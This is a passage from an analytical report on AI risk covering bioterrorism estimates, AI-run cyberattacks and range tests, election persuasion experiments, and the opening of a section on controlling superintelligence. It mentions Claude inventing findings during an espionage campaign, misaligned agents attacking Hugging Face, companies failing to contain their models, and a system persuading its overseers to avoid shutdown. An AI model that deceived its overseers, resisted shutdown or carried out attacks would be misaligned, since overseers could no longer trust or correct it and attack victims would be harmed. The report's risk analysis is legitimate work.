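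If those risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. Those figures include epidemics that people cause by accident as well as bioterrorism. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, which could lead to more laboratory accidents and more opportunities for misuse.

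Most of the forecasters did not expect AI to beat people on the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so. Taken literally, their 1.5% therefore applies to the present. But they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be a great help in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason to doubt that. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the trial's participants would complete the core set without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. So forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in practice.

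*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research group GovAI, makes a separate estimate that starts from historical cases. It considers what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a fairly complex pathogen and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly probability that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven outside reviewers gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

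Hong and colleagues' trial gives a rough check on the 10% assumption. Even at the top of the trial's interval, AI would have raised completion of the core set from 6.6% to about 17%, or just over 10 percentage points. The models of mid-2025 would have met the assumption only if their true effect was much larger than the trial's estimate. Completing the core set was also much easier than making a dangerous pathogen from start to finish. Newer models could come closer to meeting the assumption.

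A roughly 1% yearly risk of an epidemic on this scale would justify heavy spending on prevention. But that figure depends on how much AI helps in practice, which is the least certain part of the evidence.

The forecasters were more optimistic about prevention. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they thought that two measures together would bring the risk back close to its original level, even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them. AI company leaders asked Congress in June 2026 to make this screening compulsory.

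## How much AI adds to cyberattacks

AI already adds more to cyberattacks than to bioterrorism, and the evidence of its effect is better for cyberattacks. Nearly all the work in a cyberattack happens on computers, so an AI agent can do much of it, whereas a biological attacker with good advice from a chatbot still has to do the laboratory work. So far AI has mostly helped criminals and spies carry out familiar attacks faster and against more victims, though nobody knows how much of the damage they would have done without it. Losses from cyberattacks can run to billions of dollars, but a cyberattack could kill as many people as a pandemic only if essential services failed for a long time.

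### What AI changes for each side

AI can make an attack cheaper and faster, let the same people attack more targets at once, and let less skilled people attempt it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects gains in speed, scale and efficiency but no fundamental change in attackers' goals. For example, a gang that steals data for ransom will probably steal more data rather than switch to causing blackouts.

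Defenders gain from the same changes. For example, a hospital without security specialists can get checks that only a bank could once afford. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, describes how it had models look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems.

### The test of December 2026

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A model gets a general goal and must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover from failures without human help. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, AISI reported that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range in every run they completed.

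The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route that AISI put there for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

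The median cost is roughly $11 an hour, far less than a skilled human tester would charge, but this covers only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to choose a victim, avoid arrest and make money from the access.

Three conditions of the test limit what it shows about real attacks.

AISI switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result doesn't describe what a member of the public could do with the released model. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still gets through, and an attacker can keep trying, though repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice and ban the account.

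Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. The test therefore could not show whether the models would escape detection by such a team or keep their access while it tried to remove them. Some real organisations might be little better defended. When the US cyber agency CISA staged test attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations, it took over important systems at both, and only one detected and contained the initial break-in (The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026)). Two organisations are too few to show how common such failures are.

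A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who had already broken in. The result is therefore much better evidence about what these models can do inside a network than about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

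The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to navigate. AISI believes that the models can do more than it measured. That may be true, but it doesn't show how they would fare against a security team.

### Progress since April

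AISI's tests from earlier in 2026 give some idea of how quickly models are improving. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a test called The Last Ones, which no earlier model had managed. The test simulates an attack on a small company's poorly protected network. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI concluded that the model could attack weak systems once it had access to their network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

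| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much, so the table doesn't show a rate of progress. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is more useful. Like the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol ran without safeguards, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the favourable conditions alone can't explain the newer models' success. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

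The security company Irregular found a large but less dramatic improvement when it tested models on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the top category. GPT-6 Astra scored only 30% on Medium challenges, lower than on Hard ones. What experts find difficult is evidently an imperfect guide to what AI finds difficult, so it is risky to assume that models will keep failing the Elite challenges for long.

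The number of capable attackers depends heavily on how good open-weight models are. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the best ones trailed closed models by about four months, and by about seven months on a test called The Last Ones. A long test run cost AISI about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price doesn't measure skill, but a cheaper model lets attackers make many more attempts for the same money.

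If the seven-month gap held, an open-weight model might match GPT-6.2 Astra in about June 2027, unless developers kept attack material out of the training data. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its comparison whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that closed models made from the spring of 2026.

### AI's share of the harm in real attacks

AI's share of the work in an attack can be very different from its share of the harm. Suppose a gang could break into ten companies a year without AI and 30 with it. Two thirds of the harm would be due to AI, whether AI did half the work or nearly all of it. If the gang could have broken into 30 companies anyway, AI would have saved it labour without adding any victims. Investigators can often see what the AI did, but they rarely know what the attackers would have managed without it.

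In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage, and it described the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). By Anthropic's estimate, AI carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work against about 30 targets, and people made a few important decisions in each attack. Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, so the operators had to check them. A state could have paid skilled people to do the work that AI did, so the campaign is good evidence that AI saves attackers labour but weak evidence that it increases the harm they do.

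The pattern has since spread to attackers with fewer resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The attackers included:

- suspected Russian spies, who took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority
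- criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who broke into one software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations
- a lone French-speaking activist, who stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

AI probably added most to the harm done by the activist and the students, who had no large organisation behind them. It probably added less for the Russian spies and ShinyHunters, who could already carry out serious attacks, though working faster could still let them reach more victims. In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

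Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but the company chose its most notable cases and can observe only the use of its own models, so its report can't show how much AI has added to cybercrime as a whole. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and the harm it describes came from weaker ones.

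AI's contribution is hardest to judge in the largest recent theft. In late October 2026, hackers linked to North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency. The loss was about seven times the total the FBI recorded for AI-related fraud complaints in 2025. The attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees' "vibe coding", or getting an AI to write software from plain instructions.

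The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that only the victim's AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the tool gave the thieves a way in but didn't make them more skilled. The whole loss depended on the tool only if they had no other way in, and a group that had prepared for months might well have found one. AI's share of the $6.3 billion could therefore be anything from almost nothing to all of it.

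Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more emphasis on the attackers. He told the Oxford Union that the cryptocurrency industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps criminals (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). This explanation makes Binance look less careless. Segal's account points to a different remedy, because limiting what criminals can do with chatbots would not protect a company from its own badly secured AI.

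National figures would be more informative than individual cases, but they are only beginning to show an effect. In September 2026, software makers were repairing flaws at a record rate, but the NCSC had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise to widely available attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

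The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise by more than the total number of attacks, because some criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. But if AI cuts the cost of each attack, the total would probably rise somewhat even without any new technique.

### Attackers against defenders

AI has made it much faster to find software flaws, and software makers have responded quickly. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux's maintainers had fixed more than a thousand in one month in the core of the operating system, which runs on most of the world's servers (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These repairs fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that automated tools favour defenders.

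A security patch protects only the organisations that install it. Once a patch is public, attackers can learn from it where the flaw was, so an organisation that waits months to install it may be in more danger than before. Internet-connected equipment is a particular problem because some devices are hard to update and stay in use for years, and finding their flaws faster helps little if nobody repairs or replaces them. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, describes AI finding flaws in such devices and treats them as a sign of continuing weakness in critical infrastructure.

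Attackers can also more easily let AI act without close supervision. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an agent makes a mistake on someone else's network. A hospital that lets an agent change its systems risks shutting down equipment that patients need, so it has to get permission for the change, test it and schedule it. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace.

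Early access to the best models can offset part of this disadvantage. OpenAI gives approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, and monitors how they use it. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, has used AI to look for flaws in railways, hospitals and other infrastructure. It has also invited all infrastructure operators to apply for free scans (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads*). These are especially useful to operators that could not otherwise afford them, though someone still has to fix the flaws they find.

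Open-weight models lag the leading models by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long such a head start lasts. That is enough time for a large software company to search its main products for flaws and fix them, but probably not for a water company to replace old equipment. Criminals may also get access sooner than developers intend. Anthropic reports that one group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, but the group stole an AI supplier's keys to models already in use.

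The balance therefore depends more on the victim than on the model. AI could leave well-maintained software safer than before, while organisations that are slow to repair their systems become easier targets. Horne expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI lets attackers find and use weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That is sensible advice whether or not the models could beat an active security team, since most of the work is overdue repairs.

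### How bad a cyberattack could be

Cyberattacks caused billions of dollars in losses before AI could carry them out. The US government estimated that NotPetya, a Russian attack that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage. Binance lost less than that, and an attack would have to cost about 16 times as much as the Binance theft to reach the $100 billion that counted as a catastrophe in the survey of 272 researchers. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents concerns even greater damage.

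Deaths from cyberattacks are much rarer than financial losses. A 2024 attack on a company that analysed blood for London hospitals delayed test results and contributed to one patient's death. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. To kill large numbers of people, an attack would have to disable power, water or hospital care for weeks over a wide area. Even then, it would do so only if engineers could not restart the systems or run them by hand, and outside help arrived too late.

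AI could make such a failure more likely by allowing attacks on many services at once. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The later version of Mythos Preview got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither the warning nor the simulation shows that an AI-assisted attacker could keep a real service down while its operators worked to restore it.

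Most attackers would not want to cause widespread damage. Thieves need banks and exchanges to keep working, spies prefer to stay unnoticed, and governments that sabotage another country's power grid risk retaliation. Terrorists have fewer reasons to hold back, so their lack of skill is an important protection, which AI would remove if it gave them the skills of a state. Fear of punishment would not restrain misaligned agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

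## Whether AI can swing elections

AI can change people's political opinions in conversation, and in writing it does so better than expert human persuaders. But few voters have such conversations, and most of the effect fades within months. Nobody has shown that AI decided a national election, though it could tip a very close one. It can also do harm without changing votes.

### Changed votes, false beliefs and lost trust

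People who worry about election manipulation have at least three harms in mind. AI could change whom people vote for. It could also give them false beliefs about a candidate or about voting itself. In January 2024, for example, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Finally, AI could lead people to distrust the result, so that the losing side rejects a fair count.

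Researchers know most about how well AI persuades people, because they can measure opinions before and after a conversation. Fact-checkers can count false claims but rarely know how many people believed them. AI's effect on trust in elections is even harder to study, because politicians and television had already done a lot to damage that trust.

### What a conversation with AI can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the models had instructions to argue for one side. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further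 towards the AI's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the original effect.

Tailoring AI's arguments to each voter, which many people fear will make them persuasive, added less than one point to their effect. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped much more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

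About 19% of the models' claims were inaccurate overall, rising to nearly 30% in the most persuasive set-ups. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If so, an AI persuader would spread false beliefs even when its operator had not asked it to lie.

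A companion study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same day, tested whether AI could change people's opinions of candidates, which are closer to votes. About two months before the 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The American effect was probably smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump.

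Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, and that AI models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. A four-point shift on a scale does not mean that 4% of people changed their vote, though the two figures happened to be similar in the United States. Rand told AFP's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles changed their stated voting intention, but added that intentions are not votes.

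Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had been able to study its methods. AI apparently persuades better by making more claims in the same time, and participants were very poor at noticing which claims were false.

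These results are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but no one could give more than a £1 bonus. The experiment shows that AI can beat professionals at persuasion, but it doesn't show that AI could talk people into a costly mistake.

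The effects also faded. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that relied on AI conversations would therefore need to hold them shortly before the vote or repeat them.

### Why experiments overstate a campaign's effect

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. A real campaign has to find voters, get their attention and keep it for several minutes, while its opponents try to do the same. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew the AI would try to persuade them and agreed to take part, and people who would never agree to that might react differently.

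In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this raised support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). Other participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation of the kind used in earlier experiments, which raised support by 21 points.

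The covert effort failed partly because the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of the people in that group ever encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Those who did changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

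| Experiment | Participants | Immediate shift | Later shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 | 36–42% of the effect after one month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | About a third of the effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | About 10 | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 in the follow-up | 12.9 | 1.9 after 5–10 months |
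| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 1,406 | About 12 | – |
| Velez and colleagues, eight covert weeks | 2,566 | About 1 | – |

Shifts are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures for Lin and colleagues cover voters who opposed the AI's candidate, and those for Velez and colleagues were converted from a five-point scale. The open conversation had about the same effect as the conversations in the British experiments, so the covert effort's weak result does not mean that the earlier findings were flukes.

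A company that pushed its users harder might persuade more of them, but more of them would notice. Even the restrained version made people more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot is less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot only written instructions, and training it to persuade might have worked better. But they chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect a smaller effect in a prominent election.

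The experiment tested the case of a company secretly steering its own users, so it is weaker evidence about a party or foreign government that contacts voters directly. For that case, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI persuasion costs $48–74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. AI persuasion may be cheaper now, because the study used models from 2024 and early 2025 and told them to build rapport, which later experiments suggest is less effective than supplying facts. However, a campaign can easily buy more advertisements but cannot easily get more people to talk to a chatbot, and a better model does not by itself change that.

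### How many votes would move

The effect of AI persuasion on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 million people vote and one side's AI has a persuasive conversation with 1% of them, or 100,000 people. If 3% of those people switch from the other side, 3,000 votes move. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 6,000 votes, or 0.06 percentage points.

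Switching 3,000 votes would change the result only if the margin were smaller than 6,000. Most national elections are won by more than that, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The switches could also matter if concentrated in a few close districts that decided which party controlled a parliament. They would matter less if the other side used AI too, or if people changed their minds back. If only a third of the switches lasted until polling day, the margin would change by 2,000 votes.

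Reaching 20% of voters instead of 1% would change the margin by 1.2 points. A campaign would struggle to hold that many long conversations, but the owner of a popular chatbot already has the users. Suppose 3 million of the 10 million voters use one chatbot, and covert instructions raise support for one side by 1 percentage point among them, as in the experiment on basic income. This would move 30,000 votes and change the margin by 0.6 points, ten times as much as in the first example. The real figure would probably be lower, because opinions about well-known candidates are firmer than opinions about basic income. Still, the comparison suggests that a chatbot's owner could be a bigger threat than a foreign propaganda office. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect this by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers became more political.

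### Evidence from elections

The evidence for AI's role is weak in the two European elections that people most often cite as examples of AI or online manipulation changing a result.

In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five points, or nearly 150,000 votes. To decide who came first, the recording would have had to make about 75,000 people switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer in two days, or keep about 150,000 Progressive Slovakia voters at home. Smer had also led most polls for months. Nobody can rule out a smaller effect. Because the recording was about election fraud, it may have harmed trust more than it changed the vote count.

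In Romania, the little-known far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the result two days before the second round, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. The evidence was mainly about networks of accounts and paid promoters, which do not require AI. It is still disputed who paid for the campaign. The annulment was itself a serious harm because it voided millions of votes. Cheap automated accounts could make such interference more common, and courts would then have to choose more often between accepting a doubtful result and cancelling an election.

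Commentators expected 2024 to be the "first AI election" in the United States, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Reviews after the vote were mostly reassuring. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but they attributed this partly to a lack of data. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and concluded that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

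American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton (Xinhua, 2026, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*). Many of the advertisements carried no notice that they were AI-generated. Showing voters a fake scene they might take for real, without disclosure, comes close to misuse, even when a party openly runs the advertisement.

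The spending on AI-generated advertisements did not obviously win votes. Republicans lost heavily, and Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the president's party usually does badly in midterms and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, so the next elections may be a better test.

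A foreign operation also targeted Talarico. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused him of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. When chatbots repeat a false story, it looks as if a second, neutral source has confirmed it. Because Talarico won, the episode is much better evidence that AI can spread false beliefs than that it can change election results.

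In tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. But most could not recognise AI-made pictures, audio or video, sometimes not even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A voter who asked a chatbot whether a suspicious video was real might therefore get false reassurance.

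There is less evidence about trust. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it connected with AI. However, Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the election results raised tensions in online political communities without leading to disruption. One calm election does not show that trust is safe, particularly since people might react differently to a very close or disputed count.

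### Influence operations

Covert operations also offer evidence of what AI adds, because their operators use it freely and need not follow campaign rules. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian operation. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, is named after the fake institutions and journalists that both operations used.

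The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. They hired local people, who wrote much of its material themselves and apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of the work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

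The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets. They also used AI to write many social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

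An official denial shows that a claim has spread, but not that voters believed it. The operators' own accounts of success are even less reliable. They used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and had reason to exaggerate in them. OpenAI, like Anthropic, cannot see operations that use other developers' models.

In both operations, AI made the material cheaper to produce, but the operations reached their audience through older methods such as hired staff and existing news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian campaign that also relied on borrowed authority, by promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

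### Whether reach will remain the limit

Sceptics think these cases show that propagandists have never lacked content. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but does not solve the problem of getting it to people in a credible way. Voters also rarely raise politics with chatbots. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. People who do ask about politics are probably more interested in it than most, and so harder to persuade.

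More worried observers reply that propaganda has always needed people to hold the conversations. An AI system can talk to thousands of voters at once, while even a skilled canvasser is limited to one, and it can remember what each voter said and come back the next day. Safeguards on the leading models might not prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study showed that a small open-weight model could become about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o if another model picked its most persuasive replies. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer, told Xinhua that operators can also alter each post slightly until some get past moderators.

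The evidence so far favours the sceptics. Automated comments have mostly failed to find an audience, and tailored arguments have worked little better than generic ones. The strongest counterargument is that AI may reach voters anyway, because they go to it for information. In a survey by a foundation for American political consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already seen election information in an AI search summary. Few named AI as the source they trusted most, and looking up a candidate is not the same as having a long argument with a chatbot. But if people come to rely on chatbots for political news, the difficulty of reaching voters will protect elections much less than it has so far.

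Public bodies may not be ready for AI-enabled election manipulation. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the US federal government, the states and technology companies weakened before the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) concludes that election officials need more money and expertise to deal with AI. Both problems would make it harder to correct false claims about where or when to vote, which do the most damage in the last few days before an election.

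### How severe the harm could be

On its own, election manipulation is a less severe risk than an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over superintelligence. A stolen election can do great damage, but it does not directly kill people, and voters can usually remove the winner a few years later. Election manipulation is closer in scale to most cyberattacks, which can be serious and frequent without threatening a whole society.

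The main exception is a winner who abolishes fair elections, which could be very hard to reverse. AI persuasion would be only one of many causes, because the winner would need to be close to victory without AI and would then need the help of courts, police and soldiers. A collapse of trust in vote counts could also last, because people who no longer believe any count have no peaceful way to settle who governs. Nobody has measured how much AI adds to either danger.

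AI persuasion may matter more to the risk from superintelligence than to elections. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio discusses threats to democracy from AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems might try to influence the people who oversee them. Limited reach would offer little protection against this. A system trying to avoid a shutdown would need to persuade only the few people with the authority to order one, rather than millions of indifferent voters, and those few would probably be talking to it already.

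## How near superintelligence is, and whether it could be controlled

AI improved so quickly in 2026 that nobody can safely assume superintelligence is far off. The case for putting misuse first often rests on that assumption, or on the belief that superintelligence is too speculative to plan for. No public model is yet far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and available measures cannot be used to predict when one will be. AI companies failed several times in 2026 to contain their own models. The known damage was limited, and there is no public evidence that those models had lasting hostile aims or could have seized power.

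### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and works out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

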